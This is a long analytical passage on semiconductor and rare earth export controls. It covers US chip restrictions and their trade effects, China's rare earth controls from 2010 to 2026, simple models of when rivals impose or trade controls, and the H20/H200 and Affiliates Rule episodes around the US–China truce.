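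Much of the MATCH Act looks like a repair, because it closes known gaps for the same buyers and technology. It would also make the existing equipment controls harder to remove. ChinaTalk points out that a future president could not lift them alone, whereas President Trump's administration lifted the AI Diffusion Rule on its own. If the Netherlands and Japan tighten their controls within the 150 days, the evidence of coercion will be much better than it was in 2023, because researchers will be able to identify the demand, the deadline and the threatened penalty.

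### What happened to exports

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the broadest test of how the American controls affected other exporters. It uses monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024 on exports of 32 types of semiconductor goods from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. It covers four rounds of American controls that applied to buyers throughout China, but not listings of individual companies such as Huawei.

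The study compares restricted goods sent to China with the same goods sent elsewhere and with unrestricted goods sent to China, because a before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the controls from other changes in demand. Suppose Japan's exports of a restricted machine to China double, while its exports of that machine elsewhere rise by 25%. Exports to China have then grown by a factor of 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 relative to exports elsewhere. If the equivalent factor for unrestricted goods is 1.1, the estimated effect is 1.6 / 1.1 ≈ 1.45, an increase of 45%.

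| Exporter | Restricted equipment sent to China | Restricted chips sent to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −22% (weak evidence) |
| EU | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weak evidence) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |

"Weak evidence" means the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A different method, which considers only existing trade flows, shows a 36% fall in American chip exports with more confidence. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa, 2024), which uses data up to September 2023, also found that the controls reduced American exports to China.

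These averages understate the effect on the best AI chips, because trade statistics group them with ordinary processors that anyone may sell. Bonnet and colleagues calculate that the 22% fall is equivalent to an export tax of only about 4%, assuming a 1% tax reduces exports by 5%, but the control was far stricter than that for a Chinese company trying to buy a banned chip.

Across the six exporters other than the United States, equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to the American controls, which they say unintentionally sent Chinese buyers to other suppliers. American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so there may have been few lost sales for other countries to backfill, though American sales could still have grown faster without the controls.

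Stockpiling fits the timing better. The increase became large only after about eight months, when Chinese companies had good reason to expect more restrictions from the United States and its allies. The increase was 28% for the October 2022 round and 74% for the round that took effect in November 2023, after the Dutch and Japanese controls had come into force.

Chinese industrial policy could also account for part of the increase if the government was promoting factories that needed the restricted machines. When the researchers allowed for changes in demand for broader groups of products, the estimate fell from 66% to about 37%. Exports of restricted and unrestricted goods moved in parallel before the controls, which supports their method but cannot rule out a later change in Chinese policy.

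The customs data also do not distinguish advanced machines from older ones. Much of the rise in EU exports may therefore be machines that neither the United States nor the Netherlands had tried to restrict. Singapore's figures may include machines that American companies built there, because BIS did not close that route until December 2024. The study shows that China kept buying foreign equipment, but not how much of it went to advanced factories.

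### Adoption without restraint, and restraint without adoption

A government can adopt an export control and still approve most license applications, allow long delivery periods or let its companies service machines they can no longer sell. The Dutch and Japanese rules permitted all three, so both countries' exports to China could rise legally. Counting the governments that have adopted a control will therefore overstate how much they restrict exports.

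Taiwan's exports of chips and equipment to China fell after the United States introduced its controls, even though Taiwan's own controls were much narrower. Taiwanese companies depend on American technology and customers, so the foreign direct product rule could restrain them without a new law in Taiwan.

Governments may also benefit from joining a control regime, regardless of how much they refuse to sell. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) examines trade between 1965 and 2010 using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from characteristics such as their size and the distance between them. Pairs of countries in the same regime traded considerably more with each other than other pairs did. The effect varied by regime but was similar in size to that of a preferential trade agreement.

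Allies likely adopt export controls partly because governments approve sensitive exports more readily when they trust the buyer's government to stop the goods from being passed on. If so, a country can gain access to technology by adopting its partners' rules, while most of the cost comes later, when it has to refuse a profitable sale. That gives it a reason to adopt the rules even if it intends to enforce them lightly.

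Countries often joined these regimes while improving their relations with the West in other ways, which makes the effect hard to isolate. According to the paper's *Supplemental Appendix*, Estonia joined NATO, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, in 2004. It joined the European Union the same year. The data also end well before the chip controls, and the regimes studied mostly covered weapons technology. A country deciding whether to restrict chipmaking equipment has to weigh closer trade with its allies against the loss of sales to China, a much larger customer than most earlier targets of these regimes.

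## How China built and used controls of its own

China has been the main target of American technology controls since 2018 and now has a similar system of its own. Its strongest chokepoint is rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets. China appears to have first cut off a foreign customer in 2010, ten years before it had a general export control law.

### The 2010 dispute with Japan

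On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims and calls the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. Two days later, Japanese companies began reporting that rare earth shipments from China had stopped. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Some shipments resumed within days, but traders reported delays until mid-November.

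China denied imposing an embargo. It had cut its export quota for 2010 by 40%, to just over 30,000 tonnes, and Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, pointed out that exporters were quickly using it up. Some later researchers make a similar argument, noting that Japan's monthly trade figures show no clear interruption. Wang, Cook and Teixeira, in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, reply that traders did not expect the quotas to run out until late October at the earliest. They add that the trade figures combine scarce, valuable rare earths with cheap ones, and that rising prices could hide a fall in tonnage. In a Japanese government survey that September, all 31 companies that traded in rare earths reported problems. In 2012 even the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, more or less admitted that China had halted shipments. China therefore probably stopped shipments deliberately,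 though it never announced doing so.

China introduced the quotas in 1999 and reduced them every year from 2005 to 2010, partly to limit pollution and partly to keep rare earths for its own manufacturers. They had nothing to do with the islands. A World Trade Organization panel called them "a kind of consumption assurance" for Chinese industry, according to *WTO Panel Releases Finding that China's Rare Earths Export Restrictions Violate its WTO Obligations*. JD Supra, a legal news site, reported that China lost its appeal in 2014 and said it would comply. Wang and colleagues conclude that Chinese officials seized an opportunity in 2010. The officials had been negotiating with Japan over the quotas only weeks earlier, so they knew how much Japan needed the metals.

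The captain's release made the rare earth stoppage look successful, but Japan may have released him for other reasons. China had also detained four Japanese citizens, cancelled official exchanges and discouraged tourism, and Japan gave way after only four days without shipments. Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012) noted that China did not stop shipments again when the dispute over the islands caused another crisis in 2012.

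### Laws with American counterparts

Besides reducing their reliance on foreign suppliers after the ZTE order, China's leaders wanted foreigners to depend on China. According to CSIS, Xi Jinping told a Communist Party commission in April 2020 that China must make international production chains more dependent on it as a countermeasure and deterrent. He spoke a month before the first foreign direct product rule for Huawei, so the ZTE order and the original Huawei listing are more likely to have influenced him.

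China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced an "unreliable entity list" on 31 May 2019, 16 days after the United States listed Huawei. Tang (2020), in *Navigating Chinese Unreliable Entity List*, treats it as a response to the American blacklists. MOFCOM published the details only in September 2020, in its *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020). They allow the ministry to punish a foreign company for cutting off normal business with a Chinese one, so a supplier that obeyed the American rules on Huawei could end up on China's list.

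A general law followed in October 2020. Article 48 of the National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of China* (2020) allows countermeasures against any country that abuses export controls to endanger China's security or interests, and Article 44 makes people outside China liable for violations. The Chinese cabinet had presented a draft in June 2017, ten months before the ZTE order, so China would probably have passed an export control law anyway. But American policy seems to have changed what went into it. The final text contained new provisions on retaliation and foreign conduct that seemed intended as a counterweight to American controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020).

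China's cabinet, the State Council, filled in the details four years later in its *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024). Lawyers found much of it familiar from American rules. In *China Released the First Comprehensive Dual-use Items Export Control Regulations* (2024), Squire Patton Boggs compared its watch list to the American Unverified List, which names foreign companies when officials could not check how they used goods. Hogan Lovells, in *China issues the Regulations on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items*, expected China's new classification codes to resemble those of the US Commerce Control List.

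| Chinese tool | Closest American counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list (2020) | Entity List | Can also bring fines and bans on investment, imports and travel |
| Control list of foreign buyers (2020) | Entity List | Covers dual-use items, not nearly all goods |
| Watch list (2024) | Unverified List | Exporters must submit a risk report, and the ministry's deadline for deciding no longer applies |
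| Dual-use item list (2024) | Commerce Control List | The ministry can also control unlisted items for two years at a time, with up to two extensions |
| Article 49, on goods made abroad (2024) | Foreign direct product rule and minimum-content rule | Sets no thresholds, so the ministry chooses them case by case |

Article 38 of the regulation is more defensive. It bars Chinese companies from accepting export control inspections by foreign governments without the ministry's consent, which gives China some control over American checks on where chips end up.

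### From gallium to rare earths

In July 2023, the month Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. It added graphite later that year. The requirement applied to every destination, so the commerce ministry could delay deliveries to one country without openly singling it out.

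China acted more directly in December 2024, banning sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States almost immediately after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. It also tightened its checks on graphite and barred dual-use exports to American military users. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw these measures as retaliation. But a ban on direct sales is easy to avoid while other countries can still buy the materials. An editor's note to the article by Wang and colleagues predicted that American companies could divert trade just as well as Huawei and SMIC had.

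On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to pause production at some plants, Reuters reported (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). The magnets are a tiny part of the cost of a car, but factories cannot finish the motors without them.

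The controls also seem to have affected American policy. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says they helped to pressure Washington to back down in the trade war, and Wong and Jennings, in *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?*, say they helped to bring about a truce. Both are journalists' judgements, and the administration had another reason to settle because the tariffs were costly for American importers. Still, Chinese officials had seen the government they were trying to influence start to make concessions, as well as early harm to a company.

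### The October rule, step by step

On 9 October 2025 China announced its broadest controls so far. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) applied Chinese licensing requirements to goods made in other countries. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the notice as containing Chinese versions of three American rules. Those American rules cover foreign goods with some American content, foreign goods made with American technology, and companies owned by firms on a US export restriction list.

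Suppose a German company makes a $100 electric motor for a French carmaker. The magnet inside contains 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium, a rare earth that helps magnets to work at high temperatures. The company first checks whether the motor is on the ministry's list, which includes parts that contain this kind of magnet. It then works out the Chinese share of the value:

0.50 / 100 = 0.5%

The limit is 0.1%, so the company needs a Chinese permit to send the motor from Germany to France. It might need one even if the dysprosium came from Australia, because the notice also covers listed items made with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling.

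The ministry would then look at the buyer, and would normally refuse a permit for a military user, a company on one of its control lists, or a subsidiary in which such a company holds at least 50%. If it approved the sale, the German company would have to give the carmaker a declaration of the Chinese content so that the carmaker could do its own calculation. A $30,000 car with ten of these motors would contain $5 worth of Chinese dysprosium, or about 0.02% of its value, well under the limit.

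| | American rules | China's October 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Usually more than 25% controlled American content | 0.1% listed Chinese rare earths |
| Technology | Specified American technology, software or equipment | Chinese rare earth technology |
| Destination | Particular countries or listed buyers | Anywhere outside China |
| Owned companies | At least 50% owned by listed companies | At least 50% owned by listed companies |
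| Chip thresholds | 16 or 14 nanometres for processors, 128 layers for storage | 14 nanometres for processors, 256 layers for storage |

The chip thresholds suggest that China copied the United States. The ministry said it would decide case by case on items for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, which is close to the threshold in the 2022 US equipment controls. That figure has no obvious technical meaning in a rule about magnets and metals, although it does single out the factories that matter most to the United States and its allies.

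The rules are less similar in the products they cover. Mayer Brown (2025) says the Chinese rules cover a wide range of commercial goods without reference to their national security uses. Critics make a similar complaint about the Huawei rule, but that rule applies only to sales involving listed companies.

The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. China paused them under the trade truce and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). So nobody knows whether a German company would ask Beijing for permission to sell a motor to France. The ministry would struggle to inspect factories abroad, but it could cut off a company's future supplies.

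### Did the success in April lead to October?

The October controls look like what a government would do after its earlier controls had worked. They covered five more rare earths and the equipment for processing them, and other notices issued that day restricted battery materials and industrial diamonds. The battery and diamond restrictions did not fix gaps in the April controls. In the decision rule, the stoppages at car plants would have raised p, the estimated chance that a control works. Article 49 had already lowered F, the one-off cost, by giving the ministry authority over foreign-made goods.

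However, China adopted Article 49 in September 2024, so officials had wanted the power to control foreign-made goods before they saw the results of the April controls. They also gave a different reason for using it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More*, the new rules were meant to stop circumvention that was supplying military users. The rule on foreign-made goods would then be a fix for the earlier controls, but this reason does not explain the restrictions on batteries.

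The most serious rival explanation is retaliation. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, and China announced its own version ten days later. The American rule may well have determined the date, but ten days is a short time to write product lists, a content threshold and a model declaration for exporters. Chinese officials had probably begun work earlier, when the effect of the April controls was their main new evidence. The October package may therefore plausibly have been broad because the April controls had succeeded, but no known Chinese statement says so as directly as Jake Sullivan's remarks about the Russia controls in 2022.

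### Retaliation, imitation and industrial policy

The truce roughly shows which controls were retaliatory, since a government should be willing to lift those once it gets what it wants. China paused the October rules and the December 2024 ban on mineral sales to the United States. It kept the April licences, the general licensing of gallium and germanium, and the ban on sales to the American military. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States without dismantling its control system. The controls it kept serve longer-term aims, but they also let China threaten another shortage.

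One of those aims may be to protect Chinese industry. An economist quoted in *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, describes controls that now extend from minerals to technology and equipment. The Bucy Report's argument about know-how implies that a country that wants to keep its lead in refining has good reason to restrict exports of refining equipment. These controls would also preserve China's leverage, so their content cannot show which aim matters more.

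China clearly copied American legal methods. Trivium China (2024), a consultancy, wrote that the dual-use regulation took inspiration from Washington's long-arm jurisdiction. China seems to have learned from seeing at first hand what such methods did to ZTE and Huawei. Copying may also have had a diplomatic advantage, because the United States cannot easily object in principle to rules so similar to its own.

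### Japan in 2026 and the duration of controls

Relations between China and Japan have deteriorated again, and China has introduced limited controls on critical mineral exports to Japan. Wong and Jennings report fears of a wider ban. China's exports of rare earths and related products to Japan fell to 1,600 tonnes in June 2026, down 43.8% from a year earlier, according to China Daily. The dispute may not explain this fall, since exports to the United States fell by 49% despite the truce, while those to the Netherlands rose by 121.4%. Tonnage is also a poor measure of Chinese pressure because it counts cheap materials along with magnets, and the April controls were already in force in June 2025, the month used for comparison.

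*Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that China exported more rare earth magnets in the six months after the truce than in any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly among its main trading partners. A licensing system lets China favor some buyers over others, and an embargo would have cost Chinese producers far more in lost sales.

Chinese controls also tend to be short-lived. *Temporal Dimensions and Differentiation of Export Controls* (Gerber-Helm, 2025) compared export measures from 2009 to 2025 in the database of Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy worldwide.

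| Government | Median duration of completed measures |
|---|---|
| China | About 1 year |
| European Union | 1.9–2.2 years |
| United States | 2.5–4 years |

The ranges reflect separate medians for measures that restrict trade and measures that ease it. Gerber-Helm concludes that China uses export controls tactically, while the United States and the EU build them into longer-term policy. For technology controls, the data support this only weakly, partly because they include export taxes and quotas. These make up most of China's restrictive measures, and governments often set them for a year at a time. The medians also count only the 606 measures that have ended, not the 591 still in force. They therefore exclude China's licences for gallium and germanium, which are more than three years old, and American chip controls that remain in force.

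### Diversification and China's leverage

China's customers began looking for other suppliers soon after the 2010 stoppage. By early October that year, Japanese officials were discussing new mines with Mongolia. Japan had bought 82% of its rare earths directly from China in 2010, but by 2012 Ifri reported that this dependence had fallen. Manufacturers also found substitutes. Some makers of high-end glass, for example, replaced the cerium oxide in their polishing powders.

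Rare earth prices soared before they fell. Cerium went from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to more than $150 in July 2011. *Japan's Responses to China's Supply Chain Dominance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says Japanese companies made the price bubble worse by rushing to stockpile. Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think* argues that smuggling, substitution and new mines defeated the embargo, and that it showed the limits of using raw materials as a weapon.

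The car plants that stopped in 2025 are strong evidence against that conclusion. China's share of rare earth mining has fallen from 95% to about 60%, but it still does nearly 90% of the processing. A mine outside China adds little security if its ore has to go to a Chinese refinery. Myanmar sends all its rare earths to China, so its output lowers China's share of mining without giving other countries an alternative supply.

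China's share of world production also varies by mineral. According to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, reported by The Straits Times, China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, but only 36% of its mined antimony. Other countries should find Chinese antimony easier to replace, provided they can refine antimony as well as mine it.

Short controls may slow the development of refineries outside China. Investors find these refineries most attractive when China restricts exports and prices are high, but a refinery takes years to build and has to sell its output after Chinese supplies return. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that governments must keep alternative producers in business even if the cost may look uneconomic. If governments leave the decision to the market, a year-long control could stop production at foreign factories but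 end before high prices had paid for a competing refinery.

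## How strategic rivalry changes the use of controls

The United States restricted chip sales to China, and China restricted rare earth sales to the United States, even though American companies and Chinese refiners wanted to make these sales. Both governments then eased some of the restrictions as part of a deal. Friendly countries would rarely restrict trade with each other this way, because doing so usually makes both of them poorer. Rivals may accept that loss if the other side loses something important.

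### When a loss is worth taking

Suppose a control costs the country that imposes it 3 and costs the target 2. A government that cares only about its own economy will not adopt it. A government that values its rival's loss at k times its own will adopt it if

k × 2 > 3

so k must be more than 1.5. Between allies k is usually zero or negative, because an ally's loss weakens the alliance. In the decision rule, the rival's loss is part of B, which the official multiplies by p. If the official sees only an even chance that the target will suffer the loss, k must be more than 3.

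The political scientist Daniel Drezner explains in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) why k varies. Governments that expect to clash again worry about who will be stronger next time, so they will accept losses to weaken an adversary now. The target has the same worry and holds out, because conceding would strengthen its opponent and invite new demands. Allies expect fewer clashes, so they rarely threaten each other with sanctions, but the target is more likely to concede when they do. Drezner tested the argument on past sanctions and on cases such as American pressure on the two Koreas over nuclear weapons. South Korea dropped its plans in the 1970s under threat, while North Korea held out in the 1990s for large inducements.

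If Drezner is right, governments use sanctions most readily against the countries least likely to concede, which helps explain why sanctions have multiplied even though they rarely work. His argument matters less for controls meant to deny a capability, because they don't depend on concessions.

*Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) formally models the same trade-off. In its illustration, 20 cents of every dollar of American chip exports to China end up with the Chinese military, and 10 cents return to the United States inside electronics. An export tax makes chips more expensive for the Chinese military, but also makes those electronics more expensive for Americans. The best tax is higher when the government gives more weight to military competition, and lower when China can easily replace the chips. A government that can only ban exports or allow them will choose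 a ban once the best tax is high enough.

One estimate, based on American military spending, is that the United States values victory in a conflict with China at about 2.5 times its annual GDP. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions about existing weapons stockpiles. The chance of conflict is also fixed in the underlying model, so the model cannot show whether restrictions make a conflict more likely.

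Research has found that when governments feel less secure, they also restrict goods with weaker military uses. The European Union's customs list of dual-use goods doubled in two decades, and most of the additions after 2021 were less military items. The effect of precedent is therefore harder to identify, because a growing threat can widen controls in the same way even if officials learn nothing from earlier ones.

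### Using a chokepoint or saving it

Suppose a rival depends on one country for an important input. Without controls, its dependence falls by 5% a year as its own industry develops. Under a control it tries harder, and dependence falls by 15% a year. After five years, the share that remains is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 without the control, and 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44 with it.

The argument for acting early is that the chokepoint weakens even if nobody uses it. A rough measure of harm is the sum of the rival's remaining dependence at the start of each year. A control imposed now does 1 + 0.85 + 0.72 + 0.61 + 0.52 ≈ 3.7 units of harm in its first five years. The same control imposed five years later would start from a dependence of 0.77 and do about 2.9 units. If the rival was going to cut its dependence by 15% a year anyway, as CSIS argued of China after the ZTE order, the later control would start from 0.44 and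 do only about 1.6.

A government might hold back a chokepoint because it may need it more in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. After five years of waiting, it can still cut off 77% of the original supply, compared with 44% if it had used the control early. Suppose the chance of a crisis in year five is one in five. If early use barely hurts the sender, waiting is better only if a unit of harm in the crisis is worth more than about 56 units now. If the sender's own losses reduce the gain from early use to 0.4 units, that threshold falls to about 6. A government therefore has most reason to save the controls that hurt its own companies nearly as much as the target.

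Waiting also works best if the target does not anticipate the threat. A government that publishes a control and then suspends it may lead the target to reduce its dependence faster, without harming the target in the meantime.

### Weaponized interdependence and its critics

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states come to hold chokepoints. Networks for payments and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the best-connected part. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions that can use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In their account, the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut countries off, whereas in finance it could do both.

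The foreign direct product rule gives the United States similar power over chip factories. Farrell and Newman expected other countries to respond by building routes around the hubs.

Some critics think the theory overstates the power of governments. Lars Gjesvik, who has studied internet infrastructure, argues that a state's power over a network depends on the private companies that own it and their relationship with the state. Semiconductors support his point, because the United States has had to work through companies such as ASML and TSMC, whose own governments have views about whom they supply. The theory also fits payments better than minerals, because a new payment network is of little use until many banks join, while a new refinery needs only enough customers to cover its costs.

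Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), find that a country's power over its targets rises steeply as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so a target can escape much of the pressure by finding a modest second source. In the example, a fall in dependence to 44% might remove much more than 56% of the sender's leverage. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger also find that countries protecting themselves separately can break up world trade more than is good for them as a group.

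In Alekseev and Lin's simulations, American export policy alone affects the military balance less than Chinese export policy does, but its effect is much larger when the whole Western coalition takes part. Reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. Industrial policy has about five times the effect of trade policy, because each country makes most of its military goods at home. A government might therefore gain more by building a factory than by denying one to its rival, though the model does not assess how well it would build the factory.

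### The H20 and the H200

The United States began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but promised Nvidia the licences within months. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that the United States was exchanging chips for rare earths. In July, after the promise, he described the H20 as something the United States had used in trade talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the decision to supplies of magnets. Officials gave a second reason, that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, which is the argument for saving a chokepoint. China then discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

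The next concession was larger. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the general limit of 4,800 and nearly seven times the H20's score. In January 2026 BIS replaced its policy of normally refusing licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

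- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.
- Exports may not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese customers must screen their own dealings.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Chips bound for China first enter the United States for testing, where the government charges a 25% import tariff on them. Collecting the money at import looks like an attempt to avoid the constitutional doubts about the H20 deal, which gave the government a share of export proceeds.

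China's restrictions limited sales more than American ones did. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under case-by-case Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licences, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

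Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

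The H200 case suggests that lifting a control does not restore the dependence that existed before it. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, but their government had seen the United States restrict, release and tax them within a year, and it had domestic suppliers to protect. China might have limited imports anyway, since its push for self-sufficiency began long before the H200.

### The Affiliates Rule and the Busan truce

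BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. The rule extends the restrictions on listed organisations to foreign companies in which those organisations own at least 50%. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS adds the stakes of listed owners together, so the rule covers a supplier owned 30% by one company on the Entity List and 20% by another. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the supplier, even if they come from the smaller owner. The rule does not cover a supplier that a listed company runs through board seats while owning only 40%.

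The US Bureau of Industry and Security modelled its ownership test for export controls on one the Treasury already used for financial sanctions. The rule addressed a loophole that had let listed companies trade through unlisted subsidiaries. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, has to find out or apply for a licence.

The Affiliates Rule operated for only six weeks. On 30 October 2025 Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its new rare earth restrictions in exchange, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). In September 2026, around the time of a Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. BIS confirmed the matching extension of the rule's suspension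 only in November, just before the suspension was due to end.

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and did not consider public comments on the rule. BIS has neither repealed nor revised the rule. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) warned companies that the requirements would return when the suspension ended unless BIS acted again.

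| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licence requirement for the H20 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China |
| US case-by-case review for the H200 | In force, with the same halt in shipments |
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended through 27 January 2027 |
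| China's April 2025 rare earth licences | In force |

The United States and China are negotiating a longer truce. They have also agreed on a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Voice of America (2026) reported that in late November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China, and that China reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

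### Does trading a control away weaken it as a precedent?

The ZTE case is evidence against this claim. Within a year of lifting the order against ZTE, the United States had listed both Fujian Jinhua and Huawei. Officials had lost one control but still had the legal powers and the experience of using them. In the decision rule, F stays low after a trade. The suspended Affiliates Rule is an even clearer example, since BIS can reinstate it without writing a new rule, and lawyers have told exporters to use the suspension to prepare for its return.

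Trading away a control weakens the claim that national security required it. The United States now wants the Netherlands to give up some of ASML's sales to China, and Dutch officials can point out that Washington approved H200 sales to China. No public evidence shows that this has changed a Dutch decision, but the approval makes American arguments about shared security harder to accept at face value.

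Relaxing a control as part of a deal can also set a precedent for further loosening. The H20 deal showed that a president could approve sales in return for money and Chinese cooperation, and approval for the more powerful H200 followed within months. Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* says the administration never agreed. In November 2026 Trump suggested that the United States might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

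Part of this loosening may reflect better technology, as it did with computers in the 1990s. If BIS had doubled its October 2022 limit every two years to keep up with faster chips, the limit would have reached about 14,800 by January 2026, close to the H200's score. On that assumption, the new policy was not much looser than the original relative to the best chips available. It was still a large change for officials who wanted to keep as large a lead as possible.

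### Do governments adopt controls in order to trade them?

The same arithmetic helps to identify which controls would make good bargaining chips. Suppose each of two rivals imposes the control from the first example, which costs the sender 3 and the target 2. Each country then loses 5. A government would want to lift both controls only if its k is below 1. Such a government would not have imposed the control to harm its rival, because that required a k above 1.5.

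Now suppose that each control costs the sender 1 and the target 4. A government will impose it if k, the weight it gives to its rival's losses, is more than 0.25. If both governments have a k of 0.5, each control is worth 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 to its sender, but the two together leave each government with 0.5 × 5 − 5 = −2.5. Each government therefore has a reason to impose its control, and a reason to lift it if the other does the same. China's controls on magnets fit this example better than American controls on chips do, because a shortage of a few magnets can stop a car factory, while chip controls can cost Nvidia billions in sales.

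Some of the timing supports the claim. The Affiliates Rule and China's October controls both appeared within about a month before the Busan meeting, and both governments quickly suspended them. The United States had made concessions after China's April controls, so Chinese officials had good reason to expect that another restriction would help them in negotiations.

But preparations for both measures had begun earlier. Press reports in May 2025 described American plans for a rule on subsidiaries, and in 2024 China had given itself the power to control foreign-made goods. The Chinese measures may also have been retaliation. The best evidence of bargaining is what each side gave up. China kept its April licences, so it left the negotiations with more controls in force than it had in March 2025.

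The events of November 2026 are harder to explain as preparation for a bargain. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad. The meeting was a chance to offer concessions on the rule, but China's account of it did not mention chips and the United States did not suspend the rule. China threatened countermeasures, then extended its pause on the mineral ban a few days later. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that reimposing the rare earth controls would wreck the truce, so China has reason to hold back. Holding back is consistent with saving a chokepoint for a more serious dispute.

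Both governments have therefore learned that they can bargain with export controls. It is much less certain that they adopt controls for that purpose. To show this, researchers would need internal documents from before the decision, or a control published with the terms for removing it.

### Congress, Nvidia and the president

Companies that lose sales have pushed for looser controls. The H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese customers. The White House backed the campaign, and Congress left the act out of that year's defence bill. Eastland reports that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing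 it. But Amazon and Microsoft, which stood to gain from better access to scarce chips, supported the act.

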